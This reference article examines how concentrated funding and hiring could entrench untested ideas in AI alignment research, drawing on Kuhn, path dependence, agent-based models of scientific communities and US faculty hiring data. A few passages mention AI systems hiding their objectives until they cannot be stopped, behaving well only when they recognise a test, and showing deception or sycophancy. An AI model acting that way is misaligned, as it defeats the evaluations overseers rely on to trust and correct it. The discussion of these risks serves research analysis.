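# How hiring and funding networks could entrench untested ideas in AI alignment research

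## What lock-in means and how it differs from justified agreement

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, and on detecting when they do not. It is part of AI safety, which also includes related policy work and the evaluation of dangerous abilities. Some alignment researchers train models on human feedback, adjusting them towards outputs that people rate highly. Others study a model's internal activity, for instance with sparse autoencoders, which re-express that activity as a larger set of features. Others look for ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors, or try to describe goal-directed reasoning mathematically.

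Lock-in means that an idea keeps its share of people and money for reasons other than the evidence for it. In AI alignment research, a few funders, companies and training programmes largely decide who works in the field and on what. Their backing can help the field pursue a good idea quickly, but if they back a weak one, the people who built their careers on it may go on to choose new entrants, review papers and advise funders. From the outside, lock-in can look just like agreement among researchers who have found something true.

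### Who does the work

The frontier labs (companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) have their own alignment teams. Non-profits, universities and state bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute do the rest of the alignment research. People move between these organisations. In June 2026, members of the UK institute's alignment team joined the theory group Timaeus to found a non-profit called Sequent, since renamed Resolution (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*).

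AI safety is a small field. The *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that technical AI safety research had about 600 full-time posts in 2025, twice the 2022 figure, with another 500 in non-technical work. It acknowledged that its search had missed some organisations, so the true figure is probably higher. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimated that the people focused on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

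Fewer still work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In *PSA*, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026) could list only a handful of groups that try directly to align it, though they were unsure which groups to count. In a field this small, a dozen hires can change the standing of a research agenda (a set of problems and methods that a group of researchers pursues together).

### What "alignment" covers

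Alignment researchers do not agree on what they are trying to achieve. In *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three ideals that are all called alignment. Under "task reliability", an aligned system does what its developers or users want. Under "social judiciousness", it does not create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Under "takeover avoidance", it does not work towards outcomes that people would reject. The fear is that a future system will hide its objectives until nobody can stop it.

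These ideals can conflict. For example, reducing hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact, makes the model more reliable and may limit the spread of misinformation. But it also makes the model more competent, which someone worried about takeover may not want without extra safeguards. Jha and colleagues accept that some measures, such as filtering training data, serve several ideals at once. They reject the view that the ideals rarely clash in practice because they found no published argument for it.

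The boundary of the wider field is just as unsettled. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and they show that many researchers in practice count only work on catastrophic risks. They point out that such boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with and which researchers politicians treat as experts. Whoever draws the boundary can therefore exclude a rival idea without refuting it.

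Even people with the same worry misunderstand each other. In the comments on *PSA*, one reader observed that a system could follow human instructions without sharing human values, because it might have terrible urges and never act on them. Some researchers would call that a success. Such disagreements can contribute to lock-in, because when a method fails by one definition of alignment, its defenders can nearly always switch to another that it meets.

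### Why alignment ideas are hard to validate

An idea is unvalidated if nobody has yet shown, with a test it could have failed, that it does what it is meant to do. Most ideas for aligning superintelligence are unvalidated because, as Jha and colleagues note, generally superhuman systems do not exist yet and researchers experiment on proxies instead, such as the apparent preferences of current models.

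Some proxies work well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Public benchmarks for these faults already existed, so it would be clear if a method failed. The best methods also worked on a benchmark held back from the agents and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because success on them is measurable, and they contrast them with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a model more capable than its supervisor.

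Researchers can test oversight methods using "sandwiching", a procedure Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe. The experimenter picks a subject, such as medicine, in which the model knows more than a lay supervisor but less than a doctor. The supervisor uses the method to try to get good answers from the model, and the doctor marks them. A method can fail this test, but passing it does not show that the method would work where no human expert exists, because checking that would require such an expert.

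Testing also has limits. RESI, a new non-profit institute that wants safety guarantees built into systems from the start, argues that tests find failures but cannot establish that important classes of problem are absent. Tests would prove even less if a system could recognise them and behave well during them. Someone must decide what to measure, too, which Cotton-Barratt (2026) says in *Three types of automated alignment work* is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research.

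Informed people disagree widely about the same evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about later ones. *The Problem* (2024), by the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. In August 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky told Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, that aligning superintelligence is probably beyond present human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement (*Transcript*, posted by gustaf, 2026).

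Yet Irving's own organisation began from the claim, which Clark quotes, that the labs' experimental programmes are "unlikely to deliver a priori confidence", meaning confidence before a system is trained. Its founders had a motive to believe this, since they were launching a competing programme, but their complaint matches the gap in the sandwiching test. The labs' methods are passing real tests only if good behaviour in today's models is strong evidence about tomorrow's, and no experiment now available can settle that question between the two camps.

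### Paradigms, and the case for commitment

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave a strong reason to think that even a field in this state may be right to settle on something. In *The Route to Normal Science* (1962), a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he used "paradigm" for a scientific achievement that draws researchers away from competing approaches and leaves them plenty of problems to solve. In the sense that matters for alignment, a paradigm is a research agenda so widely shared that it sets the standard for good problems and good answers.

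Kuhn's example is electricity, which in the early eighteenth century had almost as many theories as important experimenters. One group thought electricity was a fluid. Their theory explained attraction and repulsion poorly, but it led several of them to try to bottle the fluid, which produced the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin then explained how the jar worked, which won over most of the field, although his theory never quite accounted for why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Once electricians stopped arguing about fundamentals, they built special equipment and studied chosen effects in far more detail. Kuhn wrote that research became more effective and efficient, and he quoted Francis Bacon's maxim that truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion.

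Commitment also shut out those who clung to older views. In Kuhn's words, they were "simply read out of the profession". Franklin recorded that the French electrical researcher Nollet, once the most influential on the Continent, lived to see himself become the last of his school, except for one pupil.

The philosopher Karl Popper saw the scientist Kuhn described as a victim of indoctrination and a danger to science. Schindler answers in *Normal Science* that commitment to a paradigm is reasonable as long as the paradigm has solid empirical successes and no better alternative is available. Every paradigm has unexplained results, so a scientist who abandoned a paradigm at the first one would never find out what any paradigm could achieve. Kuhn held in *The Response to Crisis* that counterexamples alone may drive a person out of science but do not make scientists give up a paradigm.

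Schindler's defence is persuasive for Franklin, but it applies only partly to alignment. It depends on a theory having succeeded where it could have failed, as Franklin's did with the Leyden jar. An alignment agenda with no comparable success may still be worth trying, but it does not yet warrant the loyalty that Franklin's theory did.

### Path dependence

The economic historian Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) calls a sequence of changes path-dependent if events in the distant past, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the outcome. His example was the typewriter keyboard. The QWERTY layout grew out of attempts to stop the type bars of an 1860s design from jamming, and at the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 machines that used it. Touch typing was then introduced on QWERTY machines. Typists learned QWERTY because most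 offices had it, which gave offices more reason to buy it. By the mid-1890s it had become the standard, just as better machines were removing the engineering reason for it. Manufacturers could change keyboards cheaply, but it was harder for typists to relearn how to type.

David compares the process to drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue, and each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the chance of red next time is 2/3, and after a second red it is 3/4. In this simple version, the shares eventually settle at levels that depend heavily on the first few draws. In a version where the advantage of being ahead keeps growing without limit, one colour's share tends to 100 per cent with probability one, but nobody can predict which colour it will be.

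Doctoral students are like the typists, in that they spend years learning one set of methods and then look for employers who want them. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, makes this argument for science as a whole. Reviewers judge new work by the methods they learned, grant panels ask for preliminary results, and prizes go to people who solve recognised problems. He likens science to a search that only moves downhill and so stops in the nearest valley, though a deeper one, meaning a better theory, may lie beyond the ridge. These mechanisms are plausible, but the claim that a better theory exists is much harder to support, since nobody can measure how well an undeveloped theory would have done.

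The keyboard story has the same weak point. David held that a rival layout, the Dvorak keyboard, was faster, but the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dismissed the story as a myth. If QWERTY was about as good as its rivals, its early luck did little harm. A case against an idea therefore has to show that the idea is worse than its rivals, as well as that luck helped it.

### Four conditions for lock-in

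The test that follows is this reference's own. It draws on the ideas above, but no published standard contains it.

1. Few gatekeepers. A small number of people or bodies can keep an idea or a researcher out of the field by refusing money, a job or publication.
2. Entrants selected for the favoured idea. Those who hire, fund and teach newcomers prefer people who already hold the idea, or train them in it.
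3. Weak tests. Results seldom decide anything, because supporters and critics can each read almost any outcome as being in their favour.
4. Persistence after failure. The idea keeps its share of people and money after it has failed a fair test.

Few gatekeepers and selected entrants make lock-in possible, but most specialised sciences have both. Persistence after failure is the most telling condition, but it is hard to observe where tests are weak, because an idea that never faces a decisive test never visibly fails. A field that meets the other three conditions is at risk of lock-in, but meeting them doesn't show that it is locked in. A locked-in idea may also be true, because researchers can hold a true belief for bad reasons.

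An invented example shows why concentration alone does not prove lock-in. Twenty laboratories study why concrete dams crack. One foundation funds them all, one university trained 90% of their staff, and eighteen of the twenty attribute the cracks to daily temperature swings. Two different histories could have led to this situation.

In one case, the eighteen laboratories looked at 300 dams and published a list of the thirty they expected to crack within five years. Twenty-six of those thirty cracked, and only four of the other 270 did. The two dissenting laboratories' list did no better than chance. In the other case, nobody published a list, and the eighteen laboratories explained each crack after it appeared. When a dam cracked in a tunnel where the temperature hardly changed, the foundation paid them to look for temperature swings too small for the instruments to detect.

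A chart of funding and hiring would be identical in both fields. In the field with the successful forecast, the evidence may even have caused the concentration, since the foundation had good reason to stop funding explanations that had done worse.

### What would count against lock-in

The best evidence against lock-in is a success like the dam forecast, where supporters said in advance what would prove them wrong and it did not happen. It is also evidence against lock-in if researchers and funders abandon an idea after a bad result, and if the first researchers to leave keep their careers. Agreement from outsiders is further evidence if they trained elsewhere, depend on other funders and did their own experiments. So is a record of rival ideas that had enough funding to be tested properly and did worse.

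Each of these signs can mislead. Researchers may leave an idea because another has become fashionable, which would show only that they move between ideas. Outsiders may have learned the idea from the same few papers as insiders. A rival may have lost because it had three years of research and the favourite had twenty.

The hardest judgement is how long supporters may reasonably carry on after a failure. Franklin's theory had an unexplained result at its centre but deserved to survive because it kept solving problems that its competitors could not. No fixed number of years separates this patience from lock-in. More useful criteria are what the idea has achieved since the failure and whether its supporters can still name a result that would make them give it up.

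## Computer models of how weak ideas spread through research groups

Honest researchers who reason well can still settle on the worse of two ideas. Philosophers and social scientists have used agent-based models to study how this happens. These are computer simulations of many individuals who each follow a few simple rules. The modeller decides in advance which idea is better, runs the simulation many times and counts how often the simulated researchers settle on it. In such simulations, weak ideas have spread because a group that shared its results freely had bad luck, because careless laboratories trained more successors than careful ones, or because sponsors paid for the methods that suited them.

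### Why a field gains by dividing its effort

A field that puts everyone on its most promising idea can do worse than one that divides its researchers among several ideas. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this argument in 1990 under the name "the division of cognitive labour".

Suppose four researchers know two methods for solving a problem, and only one of the methods can work. All four think method A has a 60% chance of being the right one and method B has a 40% chance. Each researcher who uses the right method has a 50% chance of finding the solution. The group's chance of success is 56% if all four use A, and 75% if two use each method. But researchers who each want only to use the likelier method will all choose A.

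Kitcher's answer was that ambition can lead a researcher to switch from A to B when the love of truth does not. If the credit goes to whoever solves the problem first, each of four researchers using A has a 14% chance of winning it, while one who switches to B has a 20% chance. One switch raises the group's chance of solving the problem to about 73%. This works only if researchers get credit for succeeding. If gatekeepers give jobs to people for working on A, ambition keeps everyone on A.

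Kitcher's scheme also requires scientists to pursue theories that they think are probably wrong. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman asked whether a group could keep its effort divided between theories if every member pursued the one they thought the evidence favored.

### The Zollman effect

Researchers in Zollman's model choose between an old method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be better or worse. In each round they use whichever method they think is better. They then adjust their confidence in the new method based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Only work on the new method gives information about it, so if the new method is better but everyone returns to the old one, nobody can discover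 the mistake.

In a small example of the danger, the old method succeeds half the time. The new one could succeed either 60% or 40% of the time, and its true rate is 60%. A success is 1.5 times as likely if the new method is the better one, so each success multiplies the odds that it is better by 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 2/3. Three researchers try the new method ten times each and get 4, 4 and 5 successes.

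Four successes and six failures multiply the odds by 4/9, while five of each leave them unchanged. If the researchers pool their results, the odds fall to 16/81, or about a fifth, of what they were. Anyone who started out less than about 83% confident in the new method then gives it up. The table shows what happens to three researchers who start out 60%, 65% and 80% confident.

| Researcher | Confidence before | Successes in 10 trials | Confidence after, own results only | Confidence after pooling |
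|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 4 | 40% | 23% |
| Second | 65% | 4 | 45% | 27% |
| Third | 80% | 5 | 80% | 44% |

With pooling, all three go back to the old method for good. This can happen without any error in reasoning, because even when the new method is better, 30 trials will produce 13 or fewer successes about one time in twenty. Without pooling, the third researcher keeps testing the new method. If the next 30 trials produce 18 successes, the average for this method, and the third researcher then shows these results to the other two, their confidence in it rises to about 88% and 90%, and the better method survives.

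Zollman simulated this process in groups with different patterns of contact. In a ring, each researcher saw only the results of two neighbours. A wheel added one person at the centre who was connected to everyone, and in a complete network everyone saw everyone's results. In 10,000 runs for each group size, the ring found the better method most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster. He then tried every possible pattern for groups of three to six people. In the groups of six, the share of possible links that existed predicted failure better than any other common measure of a network. Sparse networks confined a string of unlucky results to a few people, but they also slowed the spread of good results.

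In 2010 Zollman extended the model and found that stubbornness offers similar protection, because researchers with strong opinions do not drop a method after one bad round. But a group that was both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree at all. Groups benefit from "transient diversity", disagreement that lasts long enough for each idea to get a proper trial and then ends.

The history of stomach ulcers looks like a real case. From the late nineteenth century, some doctors suspected bacteria and others blamed excess acid. In 1954 the prominent gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and convinced most of the field to stop looking. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea decades later and won the 2005 Nobel Prize for showing that a bacterium was the main cause.

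Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran Zollman's simulations with a much wider range of settings for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They named the advantage of a ring over a complete network the "Zollman effect", and found it only when learning was hard because there were few researchers, small batches of data and two methods of nearly equal merit. Zollman had set the methods' success rates at 50.1% and 50%. With ten researchers each doing 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. The example above produces its error only because the batches are so small.

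In larger groups, sharing results less widely raised the success rate only slightly and made learning much slower. With 100 researchers and Zollman's own success rates, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The ring always found it, but took 1,977 rounds. Even where learning is hard, Rosenstock and colleagues see better remedies than secrecy. Researchers can agree to collect a minimum amount of data before rejecting a method, or some can keep testing the less promising one.

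This criticism greatly narrows the range of conditions in which the effect appears, but doesn't rule it out. Rosenstock and colleagues cite two experiments that found some evidence of a similar effect in people. In one, less connected groups seemed to do better at difficult searches. Alignment research might fall within the narrow range, since its few hundred technical researchers are spread over many questions and good data are scarce. But the effect depends on rival agendas being close in merit, and nobody knows whether those in alignment research are.

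The ulcer case is an imperfect fit for Zollman's model. Palmer's sample was large, but he missed the bacterium because his stain shows it poorly. Another thousand biopsies with the same stain would have misled everyone again. Researchers in the model can get misleading results by chance, but their methods are sound, so the model cannot explain how a bad method becomes established.

### The natural selection of bad science

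*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models what happens to research methods passed from teachers to students when the laboratories that publish most also train the most successors. It compares this process to natural selection, which needs only variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. The model includes no cheating or deliberate corner-cutting.

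The model has 100 labs testing hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. A lab can publish a new result only if it is positive, whether or not it is correct. In the main simulation, every lab has the same chance of detecting a true effect (*W* = 80%), but labs differ in how much effort (*e*) they make to avoid false positives, on a scale from 1 to 100. The chance of a false positive is *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*). Effort also takes time, so the chance that a lab starts a study in a given period is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*.

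Under these formulas, careless labs have a large publishing advantage. A lab with an effort of 75 has a false-positive rate of 5%. If it tests 1,000 new hypotheses, of which 100 are true, it gets 80 true positives and 45 false positives, so 36% of its 125 papers are wrong. A lab with an effort of 1 has a false-positive rate of 67%. It gets 680 papers from the same 1,000 hypotheses, and 88% of them are wrong. Because it also works faster, it publishes nearly nine times as many papers as the first lab in the same time.

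In each period, one of the older labs closes, and the most successful of ten randomly chosen labs founds a new one. The new lab inherits its founder's methods, with occasional small changes. All labs began with an effort of 75. Over a million periods, average effort fell to a low level and false findings came to dominate the literature.

Replication, in which labs repeat one another's studies, did not stop effort from falling. Smaldino and McElreath set the penalty for a failed replication at 100 times the original lab's reward for publishing the paper. Effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications. Careful labs could do better on average, but a few careless ones escaped detection by luck, published more than any other lab and trained the next generation.

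As evidence that something like this happens, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, in social and behavioural research from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect small effects was 24%, and it had not risen despite decades of appeals for larger studies. One would expect this from the model, but they call their empirical evidence inconclusive.

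*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes how a programmer rebuilt the simulation from its published description without looking at the original code. Comparing the two versions exposed a bug that let labs inherit a stronger tendency to replicate studies without replicating any more often. Effort still collapsed in the corrected version. Replications rose to nearly 100% of all studies because they were always publishable, then declined as careless new work became more rewarding.

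A more damaging objection is that the labs choose their hypotheses blindly. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) models labs that can spend effort on theory, which helps them pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true. High effort then evolved again, even without replication. The formulas above partly explain why. If half of all hypotheses were true instead of a tenth, the careless lab would publish less than three times as much as the careful one. This cannot be the whole reason, because labs that had to choose between better and worse sets of hypotheses did better science than labs that were given the better set. The remedy requires a theory good enough to tell likely hypotheses from unlikely ones, which a young field may not have.

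Publication records give the model mixed support. Smaldino and McElreath pointed out that evolutionary biologists newly hired by France's national research centre had 22 papers on average in 2013, up from 12.5 in 2005. But these counts can rise just because papers have more co-authors, since each co-author counts the whole paper. Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, examined more than 200,000 early-career researchers in five fields of science, engineering and health. Later cohorts appeared on more papers, but once he divided the credit among co-authors, output was flat or falling in every field.

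If careless methods were still spreading through those fields, output should have risen, as it does in the model when effort falls. Leibel's result is therefore evidence against the model in those fields, but it isn't decisive. He notes that life-science papers contain more figures and supplementary material than they did in the early 1990s, so each may take more work. His five fields also don't include psychology, one of the fields whose weak methods the model was meant to explain.

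Selection could work through a reward other than papers. For example, a company might promote researchers for quick improvements to a product. Carelessness must make the reward easier to earn, and the winners must pass on their habits. Professors can do this when a few elite universities train most new tenure-track staff, a pattern Smaldino and McElreath cite.

### Industrial selection

A sponsor can influence this inheritance without asking anyone to change their mind. Holman and Bruner (2017) call this process industrial selection in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, and their main example comes from heart medicine.

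An irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, precedes most heart attacks, so cardiologists in the 1970s hoped that drugs that suppressed arrhythmias would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could themselves be dangerous. His group judged them by whether patients survived, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead measured how well the drugs suppressed arrhythmias, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look better.

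Drug companies sought out researchers who used the quick measure. They arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US regulator should evaluate the drugs. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began stricter studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. The researchers they kept funding published a lot, wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels, and the quick measure gradually became standard, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

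Holman and Bruner stress that Morganroth had held the same views before the companies paid him. They adapted Zollman's model so that money could not influence what a researcher believed, to show that a sponsor need not corrupt anybody. In their version, twenty researchers compare a drug with no treatment. Patients recover 45% of the time with the drug and 50% without it. The researchers measure success differently, so the drug looks better to some of them than it is. The sponsor picks researchers whose methods overstate the drug's success rate by more than three percentage points, and it pays for 20 or 100 trials per round on top of the 50 to 100 that each would do anyway.

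Now and then a researcher leaves, and a newcomer learns a method from one of those who remain. The newcomer is more likely to learn from a researcher who does more trials. If 19 researchers each do 75 trials, each has about a 5% chance of training the newcomer. If the sponsor pays for 100 more trials by one of them, that researcher's chance rises to about 11%. The extra trials also give colleagues more favourable data. As the sponsor spent more, the group became less likely to conclude correctly that patients were better off without the drug.

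If everyone measured success in the same way, the sponsor had no effect, because it had nobody to favour. Differences in method let the sponsor choose whom to favour, unlike the differences of opinion in Zollman's model, which protect the group. Wider differences in method made the group less reliable even without a sponsor.

Public money can make matters worse. Holman and Bruner added an independent funder that supported anyone who did at least 75 trials per round. A researcher who could manage only 60 alone would not qualify, but would qualify with 20 more paid for by the sponsor. Rewarding output this way increased the sponsor's influence. When the funder ignored industry-funded trials, the group became considerably more accurate.

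Holman and Bruner built the model to resemble the heart-drug case, so the match between the two is not independent evidence. The model also leaves out how the episode ended. Its researchers keep their original method and cannot discover that it is biased, but the real cardiologists ran a trial that measured deaths, and many industry-funded researchers had leading roles in it. The case did involve selected entrants and years of weak tests, but researchers who had used the quick measure helped to expose its flaws. The same kind of selection could occur in alignment if companies favour methods that also improve their products, as training on human feedback does.

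### What the models cannot show about a real field

Rosenstock and colleagues treat network models as showing how something might happen in a real community. Used this way, the models show that researchers could lock in a bad idea without being dishonest or foolish, but not how often this happens or whether it has happened in any particular field.

The greatest obstacle to applying these models is that the modeller knows the right answer in advance. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner point out in a 2016 preprint that a community would have to know how much better one theory is than another before it could tell whether it should share less, which is what its research is meant to find out. As with the invented dam laboratories, an outsider cannot tell from agreement alone whether a field has chosen well, though the complete network of 100 simulated researchers nearly always did.

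The percentages do not carry over to real fields either. Zollman warned against taking his absolute success rates too seriously, since they change with the modeller's inputs. Even the direction of an effect can change. Rosenstock and colleagues cite later models in which more contact helps a group, either because its members keep exploring both options or because some members are biased and the others need enough honest results to outweigh them. Sharing less could therefore harm a field whose main problem is a biased sponsor.

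To tell whether one of these processes is at work in a real field, researchers have to measure what a modeller sets by hand. For the Zollman effect, they need to know how much evidence researchers had when they dropped an idea and whether anyone kept testing it. For the other two, they need to know whose students get the jobs and whether funders chose people for their methods or for results that later held up.

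## Who trains the professors: faculty hiring in the United States

Professors usually make public where they earned their doctorates, so researchers can map which institutions employ people trained at which others. These maps are called hiring networks. In the United States, a small group of universities trains most of the professors in nearly every field. It is less clear whether those universities also determine which ideas spread, or whether they have earned their influence by training better researchers.

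### Ranking universities by where their graduates work

In 2015 Aaron Clauset, Samuel Arbesman and Daniel Larremore traced where nearly 19,000 professors in 461 computer science, business and history departments in the United States and Canada had trained. They used this data to build a prestige ranking, because a department that hires another's graduate implicitly endorses the training. They chose the ranking in which the fewest professors worked at a university above the one that trained them, and took the average if several rankings tied.

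The table shows how this works for 20 professors at four invented universities.

| Trained at | Hired by A | Hired by B | Hired by C | Hired by D | Total trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the order A, B, C, D, only three professors moved up: one from B to A, one from C to B and one from D to C. In each of the other 23 possible orders, more would have moved up. Putting C above B, for instance, would raise the number to four. C trained more professors than B but ranks lower because six of its seven graduates went to D. The ranking measures success in placing graduates, not the quality of research.

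The Gini coefficient measures how unequal universities are in the number of professors they train. It is 0 if they all train the same number and close to 1 if one university among many trains nearly all of them. It equals the average difference in the number trained between two universities picked at random (allowing the same one twice), divided by twice the mean. The four universities trained 7, 5, 7 and 1 professors. The average difference is 2.5 and the mean is 5, so the Gini coefficient is 2.5/10, or 0.25.

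The real networks were far more unequal. Clauset (2015) reported that a quarter of universities had trained 71% to 86% of tenure-track faculty (those in permanent posts or posts that can lead to one), depending on the discipline. Eighteen universities had trained half of all computer science professors, and eight had trained half of all history professors. Only about 10% of professors worked at a university ranked above their own. The blog Infoproc (2015) quotes the finding that the ten universities that trained the most professors produced 1.6 to 3 times as many as the next ten.

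### The whole American professoriate

Wapman, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, extended the study of faculty hiring to 107 fields. They used employment records from 2011 to 2020 for 295,089 professors at 368 universities that grant PhDs. Of these professors, 238,676 had doctorates from 387 American universities. Eight of those universities trained a fifth of this group, and the 308 that trained the fewest together accounted for another fifth. The Gini coefficient for the number of professors each university trained was 0.75.

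Between 5% and 23% of professors, depending on the field, worked at a university more prestigious than the one that trained them. In mathematics and computing, 13% did. The ranking method picks the order that best fits a hierarchy, so some hierarchy would appear even if departments hired at random. Wapman and colleagues therefore shuffled the hires, without changing how many professors each university hired or how many of its graduates were hired. In 94 of the 107 fields, the real hierarchy was significantly steeper than the shuffled ones.

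Most professors thus work lower in the ranking than their own supervisors did. Wapman and colleagues estimated that a typical professor can expect to supervise only about 40% as many future professors as their doctoral supervisor did. Smaldino and McElreath's model depends on this kind of inheritance.

Departures widen the gap because, in any given year, professors who trained at universities that produce few professors were nearly twice as likely to leave academia as those from the largest producers. They may have been less well prepared or had worse jobs, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

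American universities are fairly open by one measure, the share of professors who work where they earned their doctorates. That share is about 9% in the United States, compared with 36% in Russia and 73% in Portugal. The American figure is still higher than random hiring would produce, and some universities have rules against hiring their own graduates.

A university that ranks high in one field also tends to rank high in others. For nearly half of all pairs of fields, the correlation between the two rankings was above 0.7. Wealth and general reputation therefore seem likelier to be the main sources of a department's prestige than a record of backing the right ideas in its own subject, though a university that attracts good students in one field may well attract them in all.

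By these figures, faculty hiring only partly meets the condition of few gatekeepers. Training is concentrated, but the professors in the data worked in more than 10,000 departments that made their own appointments, and as Clauset pointed out, no central body coordinates them. A candidate rejected by one department can apply to another. The danger is that departments all reject the same people because they use the same signal.

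### Which hiring rules produce this hierarchy

Clauset notes that a professor may stay for 40 years, and a hiring committee must predict that career from a short record, so a prestigious doctorate can look like the safe choice. Lee, Clauset and Larremore (2021), in *The dynamics of faculty hiring networks*, simulated what would happen if departments hired solely by where candidates trained. In each step, a randomly chosen professor retires and the department picks a replacement on that basis.

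Lee and colleagues tried five rules for which university supplies a new professor. Under the production rule, a university's chance is proportional to the number of professors it has already trained, wherever they work. A university that trained 50 of a field's 1,000 professors has a 5% chance of filling the next post, compared with 0.5% for one that trained five. Under the local rule, a department favours universities that trained its present staff. A third rule used prestige rank alone, and the last two combined rank with either the production rule or the local rule. Lee and colleagues also let departments make some hires at random.

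The production rule reproduced the real inequality and the real steepness of the hierarchy even when all the universities started equal. In the simulation of business schools, it did so with fewer than 1% of hires made at random. Rank alone never produced a realistic network, and the local rule did so only if some universities began with a head start. But the local rule better reproduced how often departments at each level employ graduates of the top universities. Lee and colleagues concluded that real departments probably follow a mixture of the production and local rules.

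The production rule works much like David's urn, so a university that is ahead tends to stay ahead. After the simulated business schools had replaced every professor once, 80% of the schools were in the same fifth of the ranking as at the start, and 93% of those in the top fifth had started there.

A steep hierarchy is therefore no evidence for or against the idea that the top universities train people better, because Lee and colleagues left the candidates' abilities out of the model. They could rule out hiring rules that fail to reproduce the real networks, but could not show that departments use the rules that succeed.

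### Whether better training explains the pattern

A university may place many professors because it attracts better students and trains them better. On the blog Why Evolution Is True (2022), a critic complained that press coverage of Wapman and colleagues' results treated the advantage of elite graduates as undeserved. Larremore, one of the researchers, conceded that the data do not show whether it is. He told Rini, in *Steep Hierarchies of Prestige in Academic Hiring*, that a meritocratic system would also produce centres of excellence that train more professors.

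According to *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science and Publication Quality Correlates with Collaboration* (2019), the four top-ranked computer science departments produced 11.5% of PhDs, but their graduates held a much larger share of faculty jobs, so the number of graduates does not explain their advantage. According to the paper, this is a sign that other departments judge those graduates to be good, though someone who suspects favouritism would read the same figures as proof of it.

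In 2015, Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore reported "a specific and significant preference for hiring faculty with prestigious doctorates" (quoted in Farrell's *Academia is not a meritocracy*). They found this preference even after accounting for differences in how much candidates had published. But hiring committees also read letters of recommendation and candidates' papers, so the preference might still reflect ability.

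*Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment* (Way, Morgan and colleagues, 2019) studied professors' work after they were hired. It used publication records for 2,453 computer scientists who became professors between 1970 and 2011, and matched pairs of them on age, gender, subfield and postdoctoral training. In 359 pairs, both worked at similarly prestigious departments, but one had a doctorate from a more prestigious department. Those with the more prestigious doctorates published no more than their counterparts in the five years after hiring. In a smaller set of 129 pairs, they did receive 301 more citations on average.

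Way and colleagues then compared 194 pairs of professors who had similar training and publication records before hiring but went to work at departments of different prestige. In the first five years, the professor at the more prestigious department published 5.1 more papers on average. For every ten places higher a department ranked, its new professors had published only 0.28 more papers in the five years before they arrived, so prestigious departments had not simply picked people who were already prolific. They also had not kept only the productive ones, since professors left at similar rates at every level of prestige.

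Even if elite graduates publish more later in their careers, that does not prove that hiring committees chose well, because part of the reason is that these graduates got jobs at elite departments. A favoured research agenda could benefit in the same way, because researchers with more students and better facilities will produce more papers on whatever they study.

The matched pairs do not refute the merit objection, however, because they include only people who got jobs. Suppose elite departments do train better researchers on average, and committees judge every applicant correctly. Committees would then hire only exceptional graduates of lesser departments, who would perform as well as their colleagues from elite ones. Way and colleagues found this pattern in the number of papers published. If committees had held lesser departments' graduates to a higher standard, those hired should have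 outperformed their colleagues, but they did not. Paper counts are a crude measure of ability, though, and Way and colleagues acknowledge that their matching may have missed qualities that committees can see.

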